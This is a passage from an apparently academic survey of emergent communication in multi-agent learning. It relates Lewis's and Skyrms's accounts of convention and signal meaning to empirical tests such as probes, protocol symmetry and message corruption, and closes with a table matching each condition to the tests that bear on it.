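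For trained agents, a team reward largely satisfies the conditions on preferences, because no agent gains by confusing its partners. Researchers can measure conformity by computing protocol symmetry or by pairing an agent with a copy of itself, but the result depends on which regularity they are testing. In a successful misunderstanding, the agents don't share a convention that x means red, but they do conform to the regularity "x means red from A and green from B".

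The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. Skyrms (2008), in a draft of his 2010 book *Signals*, points out that swapping the signals in the same way for sender and receiver leaves their payoffs unchanged. Separate training runs can provide evidence that a learned code is arbitrary. If two teams do equally well on their own but fail when mixed, and translating between their messages restores success, each team's code was one of several that would have worked.

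None of the tests shows whether agents have mutual expectations or common knowledge. A probe might show that an agent's internal state predicts what its partner will send, but not that the agent knows its partner knows the code. Philosophers disagree about whether a convention requires this much knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have criticized the common knowledge requirement, and Tyler Burge argues that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists.

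### Skyrms: meaning as information

Skyrms replaces rational choice with evolution or simple learning. In one of his models, a sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state, and a receiver has an urn for each signal. The sender draws a ball to choose a signal, the receiver draws one to choose an action, and after each success both add another ball of the colour they drew. With two equally likely states, two signals and two actions, this process leads to perfect signalling with probability 1, although neither agent needs any expectations about the other.

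On this account, a signal's content is the way it changes the probabilities of states. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, give the formula as a list with one entry per state:

log₂( P(Sᵢ | M) / P(Sᵢ) )

Suppose a goal is equally likely to be in any of five regions, and a message raises the probability of "top left" from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers each of the others to 0.05. The message's content is then (2, −2, −2, −2, −2). The average of these entries, weighted by the new probabilities, is the amount of information in the message, 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits.

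A location probe estimates the probabilities P(Sᵢ | M), so its results are direct evidence about this kind of content. Episode leakage would make a message appear to carry more of this content than it does.

Signals can carry information about what the receiver will do as well as about the state. Skyrms notes that both kinds of information can be at their maximum while the receiver always takes the wrong action. For example, if a navigator entered the blocked corridor every time, the message would reveal both where the hazard was and where the navigator would go. Skyrms adds that information about the state passes successfully only if the receiver acts as it would if it knew the state directly.

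Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, argue that Skyrms measures the information a signal carries but not whether that information affects the receiver's action. They imagine a sender whose signal travels along two wires, one leading to the receiver and the other leading nowhere. Both wires carry the same bit about the receiver's action, so no measure of correlation can show which one affects it, but cutting each wire in turn would. Probes have the same limitation, which tests of positive listening overcome by changing the message.

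Shea and colleagues distinguish informational content from a richer kind, functional content. A signal has functional content only if a selection process, such as evolution or learning, keeps the sender's and receiver's behaviour stable. Its functional content is the state or states whose fit with the receiver's response helps maintain that behaviour. A vervet monkey's alarm call means "snake" if climbing a tree in response has helped when there were snakes, even if most calls are false alarms.

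By this standard, contrastive Find-Goal messages are a borderline case. A message may carry information about the goal's region and the obstacles near it, but only the region is likely to help a distant partner. Reward can therefore stabilise the receiver's response to the region, but it doesn't directly stabilise what the sender sends, because only the contrastive loss trains the message head. Messages trained with DIAL meet the standard better because the receiver's success shapes them.

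### Which condition each test bears on

| Condition | Relevant test |
| --- | --- |
| The message changes the probability of a fact | Probe on new episodes |
| Similar messages go with similar facts | Semantic consistency, spatial meaningfulness, topographic similarity |
| The message affects the receiver's action | Causal influence, message corruption |
| The action suits the fact | Replacing a message with one about a different fact and checking where the receiver goes |
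| All members use the same code | Protocol symmetry, pairing an agent with its copy |
| Another code would have worked as well | Comparing and translating between training runs |
| Members expect one another to use the code | None of the tests described |

Neither account requires the property in the second row. Lewis and Skyrms both allow a code with unrelated signals for neighbouring places, and "spatially meaningful" describes how a code is organised, not whether it has meaning. The table omits RSA and linear maps between internal states because they compare what agents represent rather than what their messages do. They can still explain how agents can share a code, since two agents that divide up the world in similar ways have similar things to name.
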